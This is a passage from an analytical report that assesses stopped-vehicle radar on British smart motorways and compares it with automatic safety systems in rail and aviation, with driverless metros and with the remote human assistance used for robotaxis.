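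Seven of the 40 unexcused misses were in the blind spots under the radar units. That is about what would be expected if drivers stopped at random, since the blind spots covered 3.3% of the area and seven is 3% of the 232 vehicles. Tyler and colleagues suggested that drivers might choose to stop beneath large structures so that others would see them, and advised against mounting radar there, but these figures don't support that explanation.

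Fewer than one in ten alerts were false, but most of the real ones didn't need action. Of about 59 alerts a day, 28 were for vehicles in emergency areas and only five, or about one in 12, were for genuine stops in live lanes, which mattered most. Tyler and colleagues calculated that excluding alerts from emergency areas, service areas and slip roads, and for stops of under 30 seconds, would have cut the total to 25 a day.

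### How operators responded

Alerts reached the operator's screen in less than a second and cleared automatically a minute after the radar registered that the vehicle had gone. For the first few weeks the alerts were silent, and operators investigated only 19.7% of them before they cleared. After the evaluators added a sound on 23 December, the share rose to 53.4%. The sound probably helped, as it did in laboratory experiments, but the trial's before-and-after comparison ran across Christmas, and operators were also getting used to the system.

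Staffing may have mattered more than whether the alarms made a sound. In an earlier trial on the M62, operators investigated 87% of alarms even though the alarms were silent. One person on each shift was responsible for them, whereas on the M25 up to three people shared the job and had other work. The M25 trial also had about three times as many alarms a day, so the trials can't show how much of the difference was due to staffing.

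Failing to investigate an alarm didn't necessarily leave anyone in danger, because the vehicle had often driven away. But the system cleared about 8.5% of alarms while the vehicle was still there, so Tyler and colleagues recommended that operators check cleared alarms too.

Operators thought the radar detected only 40–70% of stopped vehicles. Tyler and colleagues attribute these estimates to operators who looked too late, saw an empty road and assumed the alarm was false. If so, responding slowly can make operators distrust a detector that is working properly, which may slow their responses further.

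When operators dealt with an alarm, they took an average of 50 seconds to verify and classify it. They finished 90% within two minutes, and the quickest took 6 seconds. On average, verification therefore came about 63 seconds after the vehicle stopped, and the radar's 12-second wait made up less than a fifth of that time. Halving the wait would save 6 seconds and produce more alerts for brief stops. Turning the camera to the right place automatically, as Tyler and colleagues proposed, might save more. The target for setting signs and signals was three minutes after verification.

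### The 16-minute gain

Without radar, operators verified the location of a breakdown in a live lane an average of 17 minutes after the vehicle stopped. Tyler and colleagues worked this out by finding logged breakdowns on another stretch of the M25 and checking camera footage for the moment each vehicle stopped. They concluded that the radar was 16 minutes quicker.

If 300 vehicles an hour were using the blocked lane, about 85 would approach the stopped car in 17 minutes, compared with five in 63 seconds. The 17-minute figure is an estimate, but even if the true average without radar were only eight minutes, operators would still learn of the hazard about seven minutes sooner with radar.

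The comparison has weaknesses, though. The two stretches may have differed in traffic, camera coverage or how often people phoned to report a breakdown. The evaluators also removed outliers from the sample without radar. The 50-second average leaves out the many alarms that cleared before operators classified them. It also includes vehicles in emergency areas, while the comparison sample covered breakdowns in live lanes.

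The result is good evidence that radar finds a stopped car sooner than the previous combination of phone calls, patrols and cameras. It doesn't show that radar reacts faster than a person watching the same stretch of road. The earlier delay was long mostly because nobody in the control room knew a car had stopped. An operator who happened to have the right camera on screen might have noticed the car within the 12 seconds the radar waits.

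Detecting a stopped vehicle sooner is worth much less without enough traffic officers to send. Tyler and colleagues estimated that radar on a 20 km stretch would produce benefits worth 1.42 times its cost if patrols also arrived sooner and cleared the vehicle. If operators set the signs sooner but patrols came no earlier, the estimated benefits did not cover the cost.

### Poor results in early service

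National Highways had installed the radar on every existing all lane running motorway by September 2022, six months ahead of schedule. The Office of Rail and Road's *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022) reported 24-hour tests on 17 stretches, and the results were far worse than those from the M25.

| Measure | Requirement | Range across five regions | National average |
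|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | at least 80% | 59.6–79.6% | 67.5% |
| False discovery rate | below 15% | 63.8–83.5% | 74.8% |
| Average time to detect | under 20 s | 15.7–64.8 s | 47.6 s |

Operators had to check about four alerts for each real one. Each false alert could also put a warning on the signs, so drivers were told about obstructions that weren't there. The company's target was for operators to classify 95% of alerts within 90 seconds, but they classified fewer than 70% that quickly. National Highways blamed this partly on short bursts of hundreds of alerts, and some operators told the regulator that their new camera controls were slow to respond.

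The Office of Rail and Road considered operators' slowness less critical than the radar's failings, because the delay did not directly affect the safety benefits. That is true of the automatic warning, which appears even if no operator has looked at the alert. But an operator has to close the lane and send a patrol, and Tyler and colleagues' cost estimate suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing the vehicle.

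Part of the gap between trial and service came from how the testers counted. The M25 evaluators excused 62 misses, while the 2022 testers reported the worst case for stops they couldn't verify from camera footage. On the M25, an alert counted as correct if a vehicle had stopped, even in an emergency area. In 2022, according to National Highways, the testers also counted an alert as false if a vehicle had stopped but no action was needed, for example because it was in a queue or had driven on.

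Counting doesn't easily explain why alerts took an average of 47.6 seconds, however, so the system itself had probably performed worse too. Performance had also been poor in the earlier M62 trial, where the radar units were about 700 m apart. Only about 55% of alerts were correct, and false alerts became more frequent during the three months. Large maintenance vehicles also caused false alerts on the opposite carriageway, probably because the radar signal bounced off the central barrier. Results were better on the M25, where the units were closer together, but they came from one stretch of road over one winter, and other motorways have different slopes, bends and barriers.

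Tyler and colleagues also confused the share of alerts that were correct with the detection rate when they worked out how far apart the units could be. They drew a line between the shares of correct alerts in the two trials and used it to predict what spacing would achieve an 80% detection rate. Their calculation therefore couldn't show what spacing the motorways needed.

The speed of the rollout made these problems harder to fix. The regulator found that the pace had left National Highways little opportunity to apply lessons from one stretch of motorway to the next.

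### The software fix and the new test

National Highways changed the software to improve the radar's performance and filter out repeated alerts from queueing traffic, and finished installing the changes on 14 June 2023. On three pilot stretches, the updated radar detected 91–97% of stopped vehicles, taking an average of 5.8 to 9.7 seconds, and 1–10% of its alerts were false.

The company had also changed the test. It now left out alerts from outside the radar's intended coverage area and any alert that it couldn't fully verify from camera footage. The trade publication Highways Magazine objected that the new figures coincided with changes known to improve the score. The regulator's chief executive, Larkinson (2023), welcomed the results in *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways*, but noted that they came from only three sites and that the new method affected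 comparisons with 2022.

Results from 21 stretches later that year met all three national targets. But the testers had excluded 3,286 of the 3,850 alerts (85%) as unverified. Only 112 of the remaining 564 were in live lanes, and the rest were in emergency areas.

Excluding so many alerts was sensible because cameras often point elsewhere when a vehicle stops, and an operator turns one towards it after the alert. If the camera then shows an empty road, the alert may have been false, or the vehicle may have left. If it shows a stopped vehicle, the alert was almost certainly right, but nobody can tell when the vehicle stopped. The new test left out both kinds of alert, because counting only the clear successes would overstate the radar's accuracy and treating every empty road as a false alert would understate it.

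This method is fair only if the radar performs equally well where cameras are pointing and where they aren't. National Highways later checked unverified cases from 17 tests and found similar detection rates, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2025). An independent review also judged the method suitable. These checks are reassuring about detection, but if a vehicle stops out of sight of every camera and the radar misses it, neither system records it.

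National Highways applied both the old and new test methods to the three pilot stretches, before and after the software fix, to separate the effect of the fix from that of the new test. All three measures improved under both methods. Browne (2023) pointed out in *Stopped vehicle detection hits target but 85% of testing data unusable* that the regulator's report did not include the data from this comparison. However, when the regulator's staff visited a control room, they saw far fewer false alerts than they had a year earlier. The radar therefore almost certainly improved, but the rise in the national detection rate from 67.5% to 89% can't be used to measure the improvement.

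### Results since the fix

The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) covers tests on all 25 stretches in 2025. The radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles, or 85%. It detected 88% of those 786 within 20 seconds, which is about 692 vehicles, or about 75% of all the stopped vehicles. The average detection time of 16.2 seconds gives a more favourable picture because it excludes the 140 vehicles that the radar never reported.

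The last column below shows the same calculation for the earlier years. The 2022 row is based on the old test method, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Year | Stretches tested | Detection rate | False discovery rate | Average time to detect | Share of all stops detected within 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 67.5% | 74.8% | 47.6 s | about 44% |
| 2023 | 21 | 89% | 6% | 12.2 s | about 82% |
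| 2024 | 12 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 s | about 78% |
| 2025 | 25 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 s | about 75% |

National performance again fell short of the pilot results. Even in 2023, the national detection rate was lower than on the worst pilot stretch, and the average detection time was longer than on the stretch with the slowest detection.

The fall from 82% to 75% since then is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. That doesn't necessarily mean the radar is getting worse, because National Highways tested a different set of motorways each year. Major roadworks in 2024 left only 12 to test.

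Whether the system meets its time requirement depends on whether the limit applies to each detection or to the average. The technical specification says that the time to detect "shall not exceed 20 seconds". Highways Magazine took this to apply to every detection, and by that measure 12% of detections in 2025 were too slow. The regulator has mostly judged the system by its average detection time.

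Detection is also weaker on some stretches than the national averages indicate. Six of the 25 stretches missed the detection target in 2025. The M1 between junctions 13 and 16 has missed it three years in a row, with rates of 76%, 69% and 76%. The latest rate is based on only 29 stopped vehicles, too few to distinguish 76% from the 80% target, but three consecutive misses are less likely to be due to chance. National Highways attributed the first two to separate equipment faults.

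A false discovery rate of 5% is much lower than the earlier arithmetic for very rare hazards would suggest, largely because vehicles stop on motorways every day. The lower rate also makes more automation look feasible. When three-quarters of alerts were false, closing lanes automatically would have caused constant needless disruption. It would cause much less now if the system could reliably tell a live lane from an emergency area. But the 5% comes mostly from tests in emergency areas, so National Highways would need many more verified alerts from live lanes before closing lanes automatically.

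National Highways used a risk model to calculate that radar performing as it did in the 2024 tests reduces the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 57.8%. The company is also studying whether its wider safety programme, which includes the radar, has reduced the number and length of stops in live lanes, but the regulator doesn't expect firm conclusions before 2028.

### How many vehicles operators find without radar

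These tests give a detection rate for the radar but not for the operators it assists. The 17-minute average doesn't provide the operators' rate either, because Tyler and colleagues sampled only breakdowns already in the control room's log, which left out every stopped vehicle that nobody had reported.

Control-room logs for the same stretch of the M25 recorded an average of 2.8 breakdowns a day in live lanes, while the radar trial found about five. If both had counted the same thing, the control room would have found 56% of the vehicles the radar did. But the logs covered a different period, and the radar also picked up brief stops that would probably never have reached the log. In one test on the M20, more than half the verified stops lasted less than 135 seconds, so many drivers would have left before anyone could phone. The radar also missed some vehicles, so the true number of stops was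 higher than five a day, and the 56% could be too high or too low.

A better estimate would come from recorded footage of a motorway without working radar. Testers could list every stopped vehicle, as they already do when they test the radar, and check which ones the control room logged and how soon. The 2024 roadworks may have produced suitable footage, because National Highways switched off much of the technology and provided dedicated round-the-clock camera coverage instead. Lower speed limits and closed lanes made those roads unusual, but the results would still show how many stopped vehicles people find when cameras are their main tool.

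National Highways is also developing software that finds stopped vehicles in camera footage, initially to make radar tests longer and cheaper. The same software could help measure how well operators spot them without radar. If testers sorted the results by time of day and hours into the shift, they could see whether operators miss more vehicles when they are tired or have been watching for a long time.

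## Automatic protection and driverless fleets in service

The motorway radar can detect a stopped car and put a warning on the signs, but an operator still has to close the lane. Several systems in rail and aviation respond to hazards without operator input. Driverless metros and robotaxis also operate without human input most of the time, though the companies that run them keep staff in control centres.

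### Earthquake braking on the Shinkansen

Japan's high-speed trains, the Shinkansen, brake automatically when strong shaking is expected. An earthquake sends out fast, weak primary waves (P-waves), followed by slower, stronger secondary waves (S-waves) that do most of the damage. A seismometer near the epicentre can therefore give a railway farther away a few seconds' warning.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2013) explains how the railway company JR East's earthquake detection system worked in March 2011. The company had seismometers at 97 places along its tracks and the coast. When one detected a P-wave, the system estimated the earthquake's location and size. If the predicted shaking was strong enough to damage railway structures, or if a seismometer measured S-waves above a set level, the system signalled substations to cut the power to the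 line. Equipment on each train detected the loss of power and applied the emergency brake.

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 tested these systems. The table shows what happened to a test train that was approaching Sendai station with 13 staff and no passengers on board.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46:18 | The earthquake begins off the coast |
| 14:46:39 | The seismometer at Kinkazan, on the coast, first detects it |
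| 14:47:03 | S-waves at Kinkazan pass the set level and a substation cuts the power |
| 14:47:03.5 | The train's equipment commands braking at 72 km/h |
| 14:47:05 | The main shaking reaches Sendai |
| 14:47:18.5 | One bogie derails at about 14 km/h |
| 14:47:21 | The train stops |

Nobody was hurt. The driver also applied the emergency brake when he felt the shaking, but the automatic command came about a second and a half before the main shaking arrived. If braking had started only when a driver reacted, say two seconds after the shaking began, the train would have been travelling at about 28 km/h when it derailed.

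Ten other trains were running between stations on the part of the line that shook most. All braked automatically and stopped without derailing, although at least six had been travelling at about 270 km/h. According to JR East (2011), the warning came 12–15 seconds before tremors strong enough to halt services reached the Sendai area. The Government of Japan's *Lessons from Disasters* describes two trains whose emergency brakes came on about 10 seconds before such tremors.

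Ten seconds of warning is not enough to stop a train travelling at 270 km/h. Braking at 1 m/s², the train slows to 234 km/h in that time and needs another 65 seconds to stop. But it has already lost a quarter of its kinetic energy, and it will spend less time moving while the ground shakes. If the system had required an operator to confirm the warning, and the operator had taken ten seconds, the trains would have lost all of this benefit.

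Braking was only part of the reason the trains stopped safely. The Japan Transport Safety Board notes that the shaking in many places was mostly at 3–5 Hz, which is less dangerous for structures than 1–2 Hz. The test train derailed at low speed because the viaduct beneath it swayed at a frequency that made the carriages roll. A guide fitted under the axle boxes, which hold the ends of the axles, then kept the derailed carriage close to the track.

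The system also cut the power later than it might have. Its first estimate of the earthquake's size, from the P-wave, was too low to trigger a cut, probably because the fault had only begun to rupture. The power therefore stayed on until the S-wave trigger, a delay of up to 24 seconds. JR East (2012) later planned 30 more seismometers, which it expected to make warnings about 2 to 2.5 seconds faster. A better early estimate of the earthquake's size would have helped far more in 2011 than extra seismometers.

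### Obstacle detection at level crossings

Some British level crossings have barriers across the whole road, so a slow pedestrian can be trapped on the crossing as a train approaches. To prevent this, a signaller at many of these crossings checks a camera picture after the barriers come down. If the crossing is empty, the signaller presses a "crossing clear" button, which allows the signal to change for the train.

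People miss things in this check for reasons that the attention experiments would predict. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020) found that signallers sometimes do something else while the barriers are moving and look back when they are down. Anyone who walked onto the crossing in the meantime is then part of a still picture, and people notice movement more easily than a motionless figure. At Enfield Lock in north London in August 2015, a trapped pedestrian stood in a corner of the crossing while two trains passed. Three weeks later, the driver of another train saw somebody inside the barriers there. In both cases the person's clothing didn't stand out on the screen.

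The investigators counted 64 incidents between 2014 and 2018 in which someone was trapped on a crossing when a signaller cleared a train towards it. Britain has more than 400 crossings that signallers check by camera, so that is roughly one incident a year for every 35 crossings.

Radar and laser sensors scan an obstacle-detection crossing before and after the exit barriers come down, and the signal can change only if they detect no obstacles. The radar is meant to detect vehicles and other large objects, and the laser scanner pedestrians and cyclists. The scanner's supplier told Professional Security that it can detect a nine-year-old lying on the crossing.

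The signal stays red if the sensors find something or fail in a way the equipment recognises, so a false detection delays a train. Missing a person could be fatal, but engineers can't just make the sensors as sensitive as possible. Rail Engineer's *Obstacle detection for level crossings* explains that the system has to ignore newspapers, empty boxes and falling snow, and that lasers can mistake fog for an object or perform worse when their glass gets dirty. An earlier Italian system that used a web of microwave beams met SIL 4, the strictest safety level, but rain and temperature changes put it out of action so often that it was hard to use.

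By May 2025 Britain had 136 crossings with obstacle detection. National figures for the ten years to March 2023 show four accidental deaths at camera-checked crossings and none at crossings with obstacle detection. This is weak evidence that obstacle detection is safer, because few deaths would be expected at so few crossings. Even if all 136 had been in use for the whole decade, they would have had only about 1.2 deaths at the camera-checked rate, with about a 30% chance of none. Counting people trapped at crossings would be a much better test, because far more people are trapped than killed.

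Dent and Marinov (2017), in *Introducing Automated Obstacle Detection to British Level Crossings*, expected the technology to improve safety by eliminating human error. It has eliminated one kind of error but not others. At Tinsley's crossing in Lincolnshire, which has obstacle detection, a signalling fault in August 2015 prevented the signal from clearing, so the signaller had to lower the barriers and then authorise the train by radio. He was concentrating on a second crossing nearby and forgot the barriers at Tinsley's, and the train went over before they were fully down. The sensors could not prevent this because the signaller had authorised the train to pass the red signal that the sensors controlled.

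Alarms from the sensors also create a new kind of work for signallers. In *Comprehensive rebriefing process undertaken*, published by CIRAS, Britain's confidential reporting service for transport workers, a member of staff reported that signallers at Ferrybridge were responding to the alarms by trial and error. Network Rail replied that it had produced a briefing on these crossings in February 2017.

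Railways installed the sensors partly so that each signaller could cover a larger area. Rail Engineer points out that one person can check only a limited number of crossings by camera, which became a problem as railways moved signallers into large centres. Many of those centres also use automatic route setting, in which software sets the signals and points according to the timetable. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that this lets one signaller handle much more traffic, but leaves the signaller feeling detached from it and adds work when the software needs overriding. Some signallers stop the software from using a route by blocking it with devices meant to protect track workers.

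### Collision avoidance in the air and on the runway

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, known as TCAS, that works independently of air traffic control. It sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft at least several times a minute and uses the replies to calculate their distance, altitude and closing speed. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before a possible collision.

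TCAS first warns the pilots that another aircraft may become a threat. If the aircraft keep converging, it instructs the pilots to climb, descend or hold a particular vertical speed, about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. When both aircraft have the system, their units coordinate by data link so that one goes up and the other down. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would be about 9 nautical miles apart with 35 seconds left. A controller who spotted them then would have to choose a solution, get through on the radio and rely on the pilot to hear it correctly.

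In most aircraft, pilots still have to carry out TCAS instructions themselves, and the designers assumed they would start within five seconds. Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared that assumption with recordings from the Boston area in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007). Only 13% of responses were as quick and strong as assumed. In 63% of cases the pilots went the right way but more slowly or gently, and in 24% they went the wrong way. Some of these pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged there was no danger. Even so, 24% is a lot, because the instruction given to each crew depends on the other crew following theirs. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed the controller instead of TCAS. Airbus has since offered an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself.

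TCAS does not give climb or descend instructions close to the ground, where they would do little to prevent a runway collision anyway. At 20 American airports, runway status lights help guard against such collisions. These red lights are set into the pavement where taxiways meet a runway, and along the runway where aircraft line up to take off. A computer uses radar and transponder signals to track everything on the airfield. When an aircraft is landing or accelerating for take-off, the computer turns on the lights at the runway entrances ahead of it. It also turns on the lights in front of an aircraft waiting to take off if something else is on the runway or about to enter it.

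The red lights come on without anyone in the tower having to notice the conflict or press a switch. Pilots and vehicle drivers must stop at them even if the controller has just cleared them to go, and they still need the controller's clearance after the lights go out. The lights can only hold traffic back, so if a fault leaves them dark, the airport returns to its usual procedures.

The US Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2008 that the trial at Dallas/Fort Worth was followed by a fall in runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway without permission or by mistake. The test runway had ten incursions in the 29 months before the trial and three in the 29 months after it began. This 70% fall is encouraging, but with only 13 incidents, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in eleven. There was also no comparison runway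 to show whether incursions were falling for other reasons.

### Why these systems can act alone

Each of these systems deals with one kind of hazard that sensors can measure, and each has a response that is nearly always safe. There is also too little time to ask anyone, except at level crossings, where the argument for automation is more about the signaller's attention than about speed.

| System | Hazard | Automatic response | Cost of a false alarm |
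|---|---|---|---|
| Shinkansen braking | Strong shaking | Cut the power and brake | Delayed trains |
| Level-crossing detection | Something on the crossing | Keep the signal red | A delayed train and a longer road closure |
| TCAS | Aircraft on a collision course | Tell the pilots to climb or descend | A short departure from the assigned height |
| Runway status lights | Runway in use | Show red lights | A wait at the edge of the runway |

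The last column matters as much as the others. These systems can tolerate many false alarms for each real one because a false alarm usually causes a delay of only minutes. They would be much harder to justify if stopping were dangerous, as it can be for a car in the fast lane of a motorway or a train in a smoky tunnel.

None of these systems replaces the work an operator does after a train stops. The test train near Sendai took 18 seconds to stop. Its driver then inspected the carriages, secured the wheels and reported the derailment to the dispatcher. The crew left the train a little after nine in the evening, more than six hours later.

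Engineers are trying to extend automatic braking to places with less predictable hazards. Alstom's *The future started half a century ago* describes a system for trams that uses three cameras to find obstacles, warns the driver and can apply the brakes. The company has more than 1,200 units in 12 fleets, but it gives no detection or false alarm rates. A tram operator would most need to know these rates, since braking hard for a shadow can injure standing passengers.

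### Safety records of driverless metros

Driverless metros combine many automatic protections and leave the rest to a control centre. Lille opened the first in 1983, and Fraunhofer counts more than sixty such systems today. Most run in what Alstom calls a closed environment, where only one operator's trains use the track and the public can't easily get onto it.

Driverless trains have a good reputation for safety, but the published evidence is thinner than one might expect after four decades. Fraunhofer reports that Nuremberg's two driverless lines carry more than 200,000 passengers on an average workday and that the operating company is positive about them, but it gives no accident count. At that rate, the lines would carry about 500 million workday passengers in ten years. If automation caused no passenger deaths in that time, we could say with 95% confidence that the rate of such deaths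 was below about 0.6 per 100 million journeys. That limit would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the trains were safer than ones with drivers without a comparable figure for those.

Honolulu's Skyline has a much shorter record. KSL's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* reports that its project director, Vance Tsuda, told the Associated Press in 2026 that there had been no crashes or injuries associated with automation in its three years. Three years without an accident are compatible with a true rate of up to one a year. The line is also new, elevated and fitted with platform gates, so trains with drivers might well have had no accidents there either.

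Platform doors are the biggest obstacle to a fair comparison between driverless lines and lines with drivers. Suppose a line with drivers has ten serious accidents a year. Eight involve people falling or jumping from the platform, one involves the train's doors, and one is the driver's mistake. If the company installs platform doors that prevent the first eight and automation that prevents the driver's mistake, accidents fall by 90%, but automation prevented only one of the nine. A researcher who compared this line with an old one would credit automation with nearly all of the improvement.

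A fair study would compare lines with and without drivers that have the same protection from platform falls and the same separation from other traffic, and count accidents per train-kilometre and per passenger. Older lines converted to driverless operation would be especially useful. Paris put platform doors on its Line 1 before it removed the drivers, so a before-and-after study could separate the effects of the two changes. Nuremberg would also be useful because it relies on sensors in the track bed instead of platform doors. The count should also include accidents during manual driving on driverless lines. A person was driving one of the two trains that collided on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line in 2021.

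Tsuda also argued that partly automated trains are less safe than fully automated ones, because a person might overlook an open door. He gave no figures. Partial automation has had a different problem in Washington, where the Metro brought back automatic driving on its Red Line in December 2024, with an operator still in the cab. *Even more automation could be coming to Metro* (Lukert, 2025) reported that by the start of April 2025, trains on the line had run past their stopping point at a station about 220 times, or about twice a day. The whole network had 144 such cases in 2023, or about 0.4 a day.

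Automatic trains are supposed to be good at stopping in the right place, but Metro's seem to have been worse at it than its drivers. However, reporting may have become stricter under the new system, and an overrun is much less serious than a collision. The region's rail safety commission advised Metro to postpone its plans to extend automatic driving, but Metro extended it to its other lines in 2025.

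### The plans in Washington and Los Angeles

Washington's Metro wants to run Red Line trains without operators in the cab. In April 2026, its board approved a $913 million plan for new signalling and platform barriers, according to FOX 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*. The vote lets Metro begin funding talks with the federal government. FOX 5 DC reported that automated trains could be running by 2032, while the Associated Press gave 2033 as the earliest date for trains with nobody in the cab. The safety commission told FOX 5 DC that Metro must also obtain safety certification for the next level of automation before using it to carry passengers (*WMATA to vote on budget plan that includes Red Line automation*, 2026).

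Metro's history makes driverless trains hard to argue for. In 2009, a fault in the automatic signalling that keeps trains apart led to a collision near Fort Totten that killed nine people. Randy Clarke, who runs Metro, told the Associated Press that the system restored in 2024 is separate and works more like cruise control. The two systems do different jobs, as he says, but removing the driver would make passengers more dependent on the kind of signalling that failed.

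Los Angeles is planning an underground line through the Santa Monica Mountains that would be automated from the start and have platform doors. The project is undergoing environmental review. The city already has a subway under the same range, with a driver on each train.

The unions' main safety argument is about what happens after a train stops. John Samuelsen of the Transport Workers Union said that passengers would have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail. Clarke answered that Metro would still need staff to respond to emergencies. The disagreement is about how long those staff would take to arrive. Metro could measure that by staging evacuations in its tunnels with and without an employee on the train, which would be cheaper before the cabs are removed.

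### What remote staff do for robotaxis

Robotaxis share the road with everyone else, so they meet many more situations that their designers didn't expect. Waymo, the largest American operator, employs remote assistants who advise its cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the assistants do not steer or drive the cars, and they work from four centres, two in the Philippines and one each in Arizona and Michigan.

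When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it requests help from a human assistant while its software keeps working on the problem. Waymo told Congress that the software resolves most of these requests before a person responds. Otherwise, an assistant answers, within seconds according to the company, and the software can accept or reject the advice. *Google's Waymo Tells Congress It Has Never Used Remote Driving* adds that the assistants don't passively monitor the cars. They therefore avoid the long watches that cause problems in vigilance experiments, but they can't help when a car makes an error that its software doesn't detect.

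A separate Waymo team in the United States handles crashes and can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. When Waymo wrote to Congress, it had used this prompt only in training. Tesla's remote staff have more control. TechYes (2026) reported that they occasionally drive its cars at up to 10 mph, mostly to move one that has stopped in a bad place.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, but many of the cars are parked or charging. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week. If cars averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 would be on the road at once, or 23 for each person on duty. Each hour of staff time covered about 340 miles and 34 rides.

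The connection adds little delay. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from the American centres and 250 milliseconds from the Philippines. A question to the Philippines and its answer would spend half a second in transit, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m. A person takes much longer than that to look at the scene and answer, so moving the staff closer would save little time. As with a remote takeover, the car should slow down or stop while it waits.

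Waymo refused to tell Senator Ed Markey how many requests for help its cars send per mile, calling the figure "not material", according to The Verge. The figure seems material, because it is the most direct measure of how much the cars depend on people and it determines how many staff are needed.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which put out traffic lights across much of the city, showed why staffing matters. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 that day, but that some still sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

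A queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 70 people each take 30 seconds to deal with a request, and so can handle 140 a minute. If 200 a minute come in, 600 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next one will wait more than four minutes. On an ordinary day the same staff might answer almost at once. A ratio of one person to 43 cars works because cars usually need help at different times, but a power cut is a common-cause failure that makes many of them need help together.

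Advice can also be wrong. Senator Markey wrote to seven companies, and all of them claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office (2026) said that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The claim is questionable even without that case. A car may be able to reject an instruction to drive into a wall, but it requests help when it can't interpret the scene, and it is then less able to tell good advice from bad.

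### Crash rates and the freeway ban

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes involving injury than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. That mileage is far more exposure than Honolulu's trains or any laboratory study can offer, and chance is not a plausible explanation for such a large difference. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three in that distance.

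Waymo's crash rate can't show whether its remote staff are needed, because they were on duty throughout. If the cars requested help once every 100 miles, they would make about two million requests a year at four million miles a week. If one in 10,000 of those requests would have led to an injury crash if unanswered, the staff would prevent about 200 injury crashes a year; at one in a million, they would prevent about two. The published crash rate would be the same in both cases. To distinguish between them, Waymo could replay recorded requests in simulation without the human answers and count the crashes. Publishing how often its staff are asked for help would also be useful.

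Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction. One tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, and it stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars continued to run on city streets.

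The closure can't have triggered those cars to stop and wait for a person, or at least not soon enough. This is the weakness of relying on the car to request help. A motorway control room would know about a planned closure before any vehicle reached it, and could send that information to the cars without waiting for a request.

### Laws that require a remote supervisor

Some countries already require a person to be available to a driverless vehicle, though that person's duties vary. Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since July 2021 if a human "technical supervisor" can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. Japan's amended Road Traffic Act, which took effect in April 2023, requires companies that run driverless vehicles to appoint a supervisor, who may be on board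 or at a remote site.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators who must detect and respond to problems when a vehicle has no user in charge. The government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027.

California's rules for driverless cars require a communication link between the car and a remote operator. Since July 2026, another state law has required companies to give emergency services a way to speak to a remote human operator, including through a device on the car itself. This would help a police officer who wants a robotaxi to move away from a closed road, but the law doesn't require anyone to notice that the car is there.

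The United States had no federal standards for remote staff when Senator Markey's office published its findings. The office found that companies were setting their own limits on acceptable connection delay. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Markey as worried about safety, national security and privacy. He announced a bill to regulate where remote staff work, their qualifications, connection delay and what companies must report. A reporting rule would be the most useful part for judging whether people are still needed, if it made companies publish how often their cars request help and how long staff take to respond.

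## Failure records of machines that run without rest

Unlike a signaller, a radar unit doesn't need sleep. A working detector has no body clock, so it should perform as well at four in the morning as at noon, and it can monitor the same stretch of road for weeks without a break. But some machines have failed because they had been running for too long, and others can deteriorate for months without anyone noticing.

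### Counters that run out

Many computers keep time by counting small units of time from the moment they start. The counter has a fixed number of binary digits, so it eventually passes its highest value and starts again, like the mileage display in an old car. Programmers call this an overflow. A 32-bit counter can hold 2³², or about 4.29 billion, values. If it counts milliseconds, it overflows after 49.7 days. Software that subtracts one time from another may then get a nonsensical answer, unless its programmers allowed for the overflow.

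In September 2004, controllers at the Los Angeles air traffic control centre lost radio contact with the high-altitude flights they were tracking. Gruber (2004) quotes a Techworld report in which a union official said that the radio system's servers shut down after 49.7 days of use unless technicians restarted them. A 32-bit counter that counts milliseconds reaches its limit after the same period.

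According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Probe Radio Failure*, the FAA had already found the glitch after upgrading its computers a year earlier, and required technicians to reset the system every 30 days. A technician missed a reset, and the backup then failed because someone had misconfigured it.

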